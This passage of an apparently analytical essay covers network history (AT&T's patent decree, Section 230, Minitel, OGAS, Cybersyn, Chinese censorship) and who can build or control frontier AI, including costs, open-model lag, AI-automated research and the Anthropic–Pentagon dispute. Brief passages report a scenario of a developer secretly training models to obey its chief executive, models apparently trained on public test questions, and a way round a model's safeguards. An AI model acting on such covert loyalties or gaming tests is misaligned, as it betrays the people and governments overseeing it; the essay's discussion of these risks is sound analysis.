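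citations<sub>*it*</sub> = *α* + *β*<sub>*t*</sub> × Bell<sub>*i*</sub> + *year*<sub>*t*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*it*</sub>,

where Bell<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if patent *i* belonged to AT&T and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of extra citations an AT&T patent received in year *t* compared with its matches, leaving out AT&T's citations of its own work.

The two groups received about the same number of citations until 1954. AT&T's patents began to receive more in 1955, shortly after the company had offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the group expired. Over the first five years, AT&T's patents received 17 per cent more citations than they otherwise would have. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32 per cent more, but large, old companies only about 6 per cent more.

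Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications equipment, the industry the government had sued over. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Rivals could use AT&T's patents for free, but they had almost no one to sell to. The published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also reports a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

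Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them and many useful products involve no patent. The close match before 1955 still makes it likely that the decree caused the increase. A gain of 17 per cent is valuable, but it suggests that most of the later inventions would have happened anyway. The effect may have been larger than average for the transistor. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, considered the lawsuit one of the most important events in the history of the commercial chip industry.

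### Who is liable for what users write?

Another American law often gets credit for the growth of websites on which anyone can post. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe, an online service that did not check what its users wrote, of liability for libel. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, another online service, could be liable for a libel on one of its message boards because it removed some offensive posts and so acted as a publisher. The two rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

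Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which American courts generally cannot treat a website as the publisher of its users' posts, even if the site removes some of them. The law does not protect a website from federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

Supporters argue that large sites could not exist without this protection. If users write ten million posts a day and a moderator needs ten seconds to check each one, the site needs about 3,500 moderators working eight-hour shifts. One libel case might force a small site to close.

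Other rules can solve the same problem. Since 2000 European law has protected websites that host users' posts only if they quickly remove illegal material once they know about it, and the United States has a similar rule for copyright. The big American sites operate in Europe under this weaker protection. They all started in the United States, which supporters of the stronger American protection can cite as evidence for it, but American companies also had more venture capital and a larger single market. China's social networks are harder for those supporters to explain, because they have hundreds of millions of users although the government holds the companies responsible for what people post. The companies employ thousands of moderators and delete a great deal. Social media can therefore exist without American-style protection, but companies that are liable for their users' posts have good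 reason to allow less.

### France's free terminals

France's state telephone administration launched Minitel nationally in 1982. It gave households a small screen and keyboard for free in place of a printed telephone directory, and had distributed more than six million of them by the early 1990s. Millions of French people were using Minitel to book train tickets from home when most Americans had never been online.

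The state ran the network, but private companies provided most of the services, including banking, news and sex chat. From 1984 the telephone administration charged customers by the minute on their telephone bills and passed part of the money to the companies. A small business could therefore earn money online without handling payments itself, which was difficult on the web for years. Britain's state-owned telephone service had launched a similar system, Prestel, in 1979, but it made customers pay for the equipment and never reached 100,000 subscribers. Both systems belonged to the state, so the free terminals probably mattered more than public ownership.

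France also contributed to the invention of the internet. In the early 1970s Louis Pouzin led a publicly funded research network called CYCLADES, which relied on the computers at each end to check that every packet had arrived. The internet's designers adopted this idea. The French telephone administration preferred a network it could manage centrally, and the government stopped funding CYCLADES later in the decade.

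Anyone with a connected computer could offer a new service on the internet without asking the telephone company, whereas Minitel providers needed its approval and Minitel terminals could do little more than display text. Minitel was a fairly clear case of lock-in. In 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that it might hold back new uses of the network. But French households went online in large numbers during the 2000s, after regulators made the telephone company share its lines with rivals. The company, by then mostly privately owned, closed Minitel in 2012.

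### Rival ministries in Moscow

The Soviet Union built some of Europe's first computers and had working military networks, but it had no national civilian network. Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* recounts many attempts by scientists and officials to build one between 1959 and 1989. The most ambitious was the All-State Automated System, or OGAS, which the mathematician Viktor Glushkov began to plan in Kyiv in 1962. Glushkov wanted to link a main computer centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. Factories would report their output and stocks through the network, so planners could adjust the whole economy much faster than on paper.

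Glushkov took the plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. According to Peters, Garbuzov feared the network would give more power to the Central Statistical Administration, a rival of his ministry. He said simpler computers were already doing useful work, such as controlling the lights in hen houses. The Politburo approved more computer centres but not the network to connect them. Ministries kept building their own systems, many of which could not exchange data.

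Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, argues that infighting and unregulated competition between institutions kept the Soviet Union from building a national civilian computer network. He rejects technical backwardness as the explanation, because the military networks worked, and he also rejects a culture of censorship. In his view, the Americans succeeded through public subsidies and cooperation, while Soviet officials competed for private advantage. The historian Slava Gerovitch gives a similar account in *InterNyet* (2008), which follows the network proposals through a complicated system of party and government agencies.

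This explanation still leaves the Soviet system partly responsible. Where planners set every factory's targets, a ministry gains power by controlling information, and a factory manager has good reason to hide spare capacity. A network that exposed the information and the spare capacity was bound to meet opposition. But comparing OGAS with the ARPANET is unfair to the Soviet Union. The ARPANET began with four research sites, and ARPA could pay for it without asking rival departments. Glushkov wanted to reorganise a superpower's economy, and no Western government built a system like that either.

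Soviet programmers eventually built a smaller network on their own initiative. In 1990 a group in Moscow set up Relcom, which connected computers in several cities by telephone and linked them to Finland. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991 and took control of television, Relcom carried news in and out of the country. The plotters apparently had not thought to cut it off, although the coup failed for many other reasons.

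### Chile's telex machines

Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile tried to manage part of the economy by computer with far less equipment. In 1971 it hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design Project Cybersyn for the industries it was nationalising. Factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a single mainframe checked them for unusual changes. Beer wanted workers and managers to deal with a problem before the system passed it to anyone higher up.

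Cybersyn is best known for its futuristic control room, which never got beyond a prototype. The telex network was more useful. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to find out where goods and roads were blocked and to direct the trucks still running, which helped the government survive the strike. The statistical software was less successful because the figures often arrived too late to act on. According to the historian Eden Medina, about a quarter of the nationalised companies had joined the system to some degree by May 1973. A military coup overthrew Allende that September, and the new government abandoned the project.

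Cybersyn shows that a poor, democratic country with a socialist government could build a useful national network from ordinary equipment. It did not run long enough to show whether such a network can manage an economy. Beer designed it to give factories more freedom, but critics at the time feared central control, and in practice workers had little say in it. A later government could probably have used the same telex lines to give orders.

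### China's controlled internet

In March 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". He was arguing for closer trade with China, and he expected the internet to spread freedom there. At the time, a few per cent of Chinese people were online. By 2025 China had more than 1.1 billion internet users, and the Communist Party was still firmly in power.

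The government began by controlling the physical connections. Since 1996 its rules have required all international traffic to pass through approved gateways. Equipment there can block particular addresses, cut a connection when it detects a forbidden word, or give a false answer when a computer looks up the address of a banned site. Vermeer suggests that the internet's designers might have made censorship harder by building the address lookup system differently. Inside the country, the government relies on companies that need its permission to operate, and it makes users register under their real names.

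China had no part in inventing the internet, and its companies copied many early services from American ones before improving on them. They made paying by phone an everyday habit before most Western companies did, and have since become strong competitors in short videos and AI. Censorship may even have helped some of them, because it blocked their biggest rivals, Google and Facebook. An open society may have been important to the internet's invention, but China has shown that a country can adopt and improve the internet without one.

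Censors can leave a lot of criticism online without losing control. In a 2013 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites before the censors could reach them, then checked which were deleted. Criticism of officials often survived. The censors mainly deleted posts that might bring people onto the streets, whether the posts criticised the government or supported it. This control has limits. In November 2022, videos of protests against China's Covid restrictions spread faster than the censors could delete them. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though it may already have been planning to.

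Clinton was wrong about China, but not about every country. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya used surveys from 116 countries to study the spread of fast mobile internet between 2008 and 2017. People's approval of their government generally fell when they got access, but not where the government censored the internet.

Censorship can also work without blocking everyone. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software that got round the censorship. About half never used it, and almost none of the rest used it to read foreign news. Students who also received small rewards for answering quizzes about foreign news started to read it. They kept reading after the rewards stopped and came to trust their government less.

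## Who has been able to build frontier AI, and what did they need?

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 it comes mainly from the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies build models that trail the best American ones by months. The best models with downloadable *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, are Chinese. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run such a model without the developer's permission.

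### Owners and funders

OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test of whether a developer's legal form matters. It began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million, which was not enough to pay for the computing that frontier AI required. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise that money from investors. In October 2025 that arm became a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept control through its right to appoint the directors and received about 26 per cent of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

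Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its directors, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls it | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes | Alphabet's profits, mostly from advertising |
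| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | A board that a non-profit foundation appoints | Microsoft and other investors, customers |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | A board with a majority that a trust can choose | Amazon, Google and other investors, customers |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since 2026 | Its founder, Elon Musk | SpaceX and outside investors |
| DeepSeek | Chinese private company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | At first, Liang's hedge fund |
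| Moonshot AI | Chinese private company | Founders and investors | Venture capital, including from Alibaba |
| Z.ai | Chinese company listed in Hong Kong | Founders and investors, some of them state-backed | Shareholders, customers |

Companies of all these forms have built strong models, so frontier AI does not require a particular charter or board. Chinese developers do not have to give their weights away, either. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the largest for paying customers. The developers all have an owner or investors willing to lose a great deal of money for several years.

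### What a training run costs

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and count five to ten American firms that produce them. Developers rarely publish their own figures. But anyone with an estimate of *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model, can work out roughly what the computing would cost to rent:

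cost = (training compute ÷ calculations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour.

Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard AI chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, or 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. The table assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. It applies these figures to estimates of compute from the research institute Epoch AI, which labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The last column is the model's score on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests.

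| Model | Released | Training compute | Rental cost | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $690 million | 145,000 | 200 megawatts | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $92 million | 19,000 | 27 megawatts | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $8 million | 1,700 | 2 megawatts | 148 |

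These sums cover only the final training run. DeepSeek used the same $2 price in December 2024 when it reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, and it warned that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The sums also leave out salaries and the chips used to run the model for users after release.

Spending on buildings and equipment is far larger. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In February 2026, Alphabet alone planned to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion that year. Building a model does not require spending this much, because much of the equipment serves Alphabet's cloud customers and its other products. Developers can also rent computing capacity. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, with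 more than a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Renting serves the same purpose as owning data centres, but it leaves Anthropic dependent on Google, which is also its investor and competitor.

There doesn't seem to be a fixed minimum number of staff needed to build frontier AI, since developers vary widely in size. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released V3, and OpenAI had roughly ten times as many. Chips and power come closer to a minimum requirement, because a model that takes too long to train will be outdated when it is finished. With a tenth of the chips in the table, Grok 4 would have taken 1,000 days to train, and rivals would have overtaken it long before then.

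Frontier AI developers need money mainly to buy chips. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a chain in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure affects capability, and the hope of higher productivity attracts more finance. The paper is conceptual and has no measurements, but the last link is a weakness because investors who stop expecting a return can end a developer's programme even if its technology works.

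### Why no university or public laboratory?

A public laboratory could afford a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, and one group has paid for a similar one. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), trained on 15 trillion *tokens*, or fragments of words. This took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, which is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Apertus was still well behind the leading models of the time.

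So a shortage of chips cannot be the whole explanation. Moonshot used a more efficient design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token, and did a lot of extra training on tasks such as coding. The Swiss team instead aimed for a fully open model and left out data whose owners had objected to AI training. Universities also struggle to keep people with these skills, because companies can pay them many times an academic salary and give them far more chips to experiment with.

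A government could pay those salaries if it chose to. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, whose Falcon 180B was among the best open-weight models of 2023, though the institute has since fallen behind the leading developers. The United States has El Capitan, a supercomputer with about 44,000 chips suitable for AI, but it is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. No government is known to have spent as much on training its own model as the leading companies have spent on theirs. The absence of public laboratories from the frontier therefore reflects governments' funding choices, and is weak evidence that they could not build frontier AI.

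The distinction between university and company is also not always clear. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Epoch AI credits its GLM-4.6 model to both. Researchers at Tsinghua could do academic science and frontier work together until frontier work became too expensive for a university budget.

### A minimum that keeps moving

Companies with few chips do not stay behind for good, as they would if building a model of a given ability needed a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its general index. Its earlier estimate was three months.

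Other measures give longer gaps, especially for skills that matter to security. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions and finds that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This suggests that some developers had trained their models on the public questions or very similar material. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months for the same kind of skill.

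A lag in months can also hide how far ahead the leader is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score as an open model. By this method, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its score of 51 matched GPT-5.4's. But the best closed model available that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Followers can keep up on small budgets because the compute needed for a given ability falls so fast. Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with little more than 1 per cent of the training compute. That comparison probably exaggerates the trend, since Grok 4's figure is uncertain and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Kimi K2.5 needed about an eleventh of the training compute used for GPT-5. The leaders' own smaller models also catch up quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's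 o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months, which is one reason people argue over whether laws should use compute thresholds.

Part of the saving comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation only works if somebody has already built the stronger model, so the low cost of following is poor evidence that anyone could advance the frontier as cheaply. However, DeepSeek has also published original methods that its American rivals can use.

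Chinese developers have relied on foreign chips as well. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded partly by renting them in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. In November 2026 a new American rule began to require licences for much of this remote use. If Chinese models now fall a year or more behind, the case that frontier AI requires a hard minimum of computing power will look stronger.

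Current evidence suggests that the minimum needed to build frontier AI depends on rivals. A developer can match last year's best model with a few thousand chips and a few hundred skilled people, but staying ahead takes whatever the next-richest competitor is prepared to spend. This is much closer to the military and economic competition Dafoe describes than to Engels's steam engine, where the requirements come from the machinery itself.

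### AI that does AI research

Developers increasingly use AI to write code, run experiments and look for faults in training. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see this as a sign that AI research will be fully automated. If they are right, a developer might need fewer researchers but more computing power.

OpenAI's own figures fit that prediction. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the hours worked by the company's researchers with those worked by their *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Until June 2026 the agents worked fewer hours in total, but by mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human one. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000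 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower than its prices, but for its heaviest users the computing may well cost more than a good salary.

In the six months to July, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI also says computing power is a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. An episode in August supports this. In one large category of training, security restrictions cut the number of chips working on Astra, OpenAI's newest class of models, by 59.2 per cent in a week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because they moved other projects on to the free chips and offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

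Google has been more doubtful about the overall effect. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25 per cent of the company's new code in October 2024 and 75 per cent by 2026, and that human developers then review it. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans were still involved.

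A lot of automation can produce only a little acceleration when it affects just part of the work. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*).

If coding takes 30 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project would go only 1.37 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.43, because the other 70 per cent of the time goes on choosing ideas and waiting for experiments to finish.

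Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. He told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. An interview about new products deserves less weight than a safety report, but the two accounts may both be true, because AI can help produce several versions of a model quickly without speeding up the underlying research much.

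Automated research might let fifty good researchers with thousands of AI agents compete with a company of several thousand people, but they would need a rich backer or a cloud company to provide the chips. Automation could also remove an informal check on the people in charge, because a leader who can replace most of the staff with agents has less reason to fear a walkout. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

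### Does AI suit dictators, or need free societies?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could remove an old weakness of dictatorships. Soviet planners could not process all the information they collected in Moscow, but AI might be able to, and it might work better with more information in one place. This argument is about using AI and does not imply that central planners are good at building it. The Chinese record suggests otherwise, since DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund and Moonshot is a start-up funded by venture capital.

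Chinese companies have built capable AI models without the security of a free society, which innovators are often said to need. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) summarises the usual reasons for that view: autocrats fear the changes that new technology brings, and inventors fear that the state will seize what they build. Its example is Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who by its account spent months in detention after angering the Communist Party. Alibaba later produced some of the most widely used open-weight models in the world. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies train them to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. This makes them unreliable on Chinese politics, but they are still good at mathematics and code.

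American developers remain ahead, which might be due to political freedom, deeper capital markets, the ability to attract foreign researchers or the export controls that keep the best chips from their rivals. With only two countries at or near the frontier, nobody can separate these causes. China's models show that a developer in an authoritarian state can get within months of the frontier, at least while it can learn from competitors in a freer one.

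### Facial recognition in China

Beraja and colleagues provide the best evidence that one kind of AI and an authoritarian government can strengthen each other. They studied facial recognition, which Chinese police use to identify people on camera. Their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. They combined these with official records of the new software that facial-recognition companies registered.

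The economists first asked whether unrest leads the authorities to buy AI. Local police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest. The agencies later hired fewer police and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Unrest and police budgets might both rise in places that are changing quickly, so the economists also used weather that makes protests more likely, since the weather does not depend on what the police plan to buy. The results were similar.

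Next they tested whether the purchases reduced protest. Weather that usually increases protest had a smaller effect where the police had already acquired more facial recognition. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes did not have this effect, which suggests that the police systems themselves were responsible.

Finally, Beraja and colleagues examined what happened to the suppliers. They called a contract politically motivated if a security agency signed it in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these products were commercial software with no connection to the police. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, and companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

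The design is careful, but the unrest data come from news reports, so they will miss protests that censors kept out of the news. The number of new products is a poor measure of their originality, and the economists describe most of them as small inventions. The economists do not conclude that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. Facial recognition is also a narrow technology that learns from pictures of faces, which the police have in large numbers but which are of little use to a company training a chatbot.

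In Winner's terms, the study supports strong compatibility between surveillance AI and authoritarian rule, but it gives no reason to think that either requires the other. Security contracts in places with little unrest also helped companies' commercial software, though perhaps slightly less. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having the government as a customer. Beraja and colleagues point to American military research, which led to the internet. A democracy could offer its companies similar help by buying, say, software that reads medical scans, as long as it let them reuse what they learned.

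## Will more capable AI have to be built or controlled by the state?

Private companies have built every frontier AI system so far, but some people expect governments to take over as the systems become more powerful. *Nationalisation* is the transfer of a company, or of effective control over it, to the state. Ownership and control do not always go together. A government can own a developer and let its managers run it, or it can decide who may use a private developer's models without owning any shares. It can also just supervise, setting rules and checking that the developer follows them. Most arguments for a takeover are stronger arguments for control or supervision than for ownership.

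### Four arguments for a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and would then improve very quickly. He found it absurd that the American government would let a San Francisco start-up develop such AI, and he expected a state project in some form by 2027 or 2028. The government could do this without seizing companies, by forming a venture with developers and cloud companies that resembled a defence contract. A few hundred leading researchers might work at a secure site.

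Aschenbrenner's main reason was military. If AI can break into enemy computers or design new weapons, a state will not want private owners to decide how to use it, much as Winner thought that atom bombs need a strict chain of command. This is a good argument for state control, because an army cannot rely on a supplier who might withdraw in the middle of a war, and citizens did not elect the supplier. But it does little to justify state ownership. Private companies build America's fighter aircraft and contractors run its nuclear weapons laboratories, while the state keeps custody of the finished weapons and decides when to use them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly treats custody, access and the authority to release a model as more important than formal ownership.

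One argument for state control is that it would better protect AI secrets from theft. A model's weights are a computer file, so a thief who copies them gets the result of an entire training run. Aschenbrenner thought that companies guarded their secrets far too poorly to stop Chinese spies, and that only a state could do better. But a private company can work under the state's security rules, as defence contractors do. Anthropic, for example, received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

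State projects leak too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atom bombs. He concludes that even with that level of security, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. The need for secrecy is therefore a reason for strict supervision of security, and perhaps for help from the intelligence services, but not for state ownership.

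A third argument is that AI could cause harms too large for anyone but the state to cover. American utilities would not load fuel into their reactors until somebody took on the risk of a catastrophe. AI developers, by contrast, kept releasing models after the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. Private companies can evidently build AI without full insurance, but the public then bears the risk. A developer's high valuation would do little to protect victims, because its shares would probably collapse just as they made their claims. This supports compulsory insurance, or a public guarantee with inspections attached. The state would not need to own the developer, and if it did, taxpayers would be liable for everything.

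The newest argument is that a company could become more powerful than its government. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading developers have been within a few months of each other for years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same lead in months becomes a much larger lead in ability. If research ran ten times as fast, for example, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old speed, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The army and police might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to defend themselves against that same AI. Cotra writes that if the company had secretly trained its models to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons.

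Cotra suggests supervision rather than state ownership. Developers would have to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and a third party would check both. These requirements are demanding, and they might come too late if the leader pulled ahead within weeks. The argument also depends on a speed-up that Google had not found in its own research by October 2026. But state ownership would not remove the danger Cotra describes, because it would give the same power to whoever ran the government, and a president with an unbeatable AI might be no easier to remove than a chief executive.

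### Control without ownership

By December 2026 the United States had no project of the kind Aschenbrenner forecast, although his deadline had not passed. He was right that the state would be drawn in. The Cairo Review describes a likely sequence in which the US government first demands information about new models, then sets conditions for their release, then brings the developers into classified work. It would seize a company only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

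Each stage short of seizure has already partly happened. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but invited developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Engineers from Anthropic have worked inside the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications. The government also had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model because officials believed somebody had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. The Cairo Review wrote that the cloud company Amazon Web Services had reportedly alerted officials, and that nobody had settled who had the authority to delay a model. The government was able to influence a release without ownership, but it had to improvise.

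China has even less need to seize its developers, because its government can already steer them through model registration, data rules, state purchases and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs who made the companies useful, and that Chinese policy documents show that officials worry about this. It expects Beijing to consider seizure mainly if a company became indispensable and still resisted guidance, or in a crisis such as a war over Taiwan. The two countries closest to the frontier have very different political systems, yet neither has nationalised a leading developer.

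### What could the government make Anthropic do?

A dispute in early 2026 tested how far a state can compel a private developer. The main facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human direction.

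These limits existed only on paper, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and could not alter or shut down a model once it was on the military's systems. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

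The department replied that the government, not a contractor, should decide how to fight within the law. It also denied wanting to conduct mass surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reports an argument over whether Claude could help shoot down a missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei said the military could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence. The official's story may be wrong, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because a missile attack would leave little time to negotiate an exception to a contract.

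On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders first in an emergency, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

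Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement.

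Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no proper chance to respond, and had no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

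In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the disagreement. The majority held that a company's motives do not matter, so openly enforcing restrictions on a product can make it a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree.

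If the appeals ruling stands, the government can make it very expensive for a developer to refuse its terms. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. But the company did not consent, and the government never used the Defense Production Act. Experts disagree about whether that law would have applied. So nobody knows whether the US government can force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms, let alone train a new one.

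The military did not need to own Anthropic to get AI without the two restrictions. Officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted it for classified work. Several competing suppliers thus provided much of what a state laboratory would have. The government still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April the company announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Journalists soon reported that the NSA and NASA were using it. A government that depends on the newest model and the company that makes it each have some power over the other.

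### Arguments for and against nationalisation

Some writers want the state to own AI developers even if the technology doesn't require it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) make an economic case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give similar ones away. Investors may therefore decide that the two companies will never make enough money, even though many people find their products useful. If so, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the companies as they fail. Public laboratories would develop the models, much as national laboratories do other research, and public utilities would run the data centres. Congress could then limit training to what served the public.

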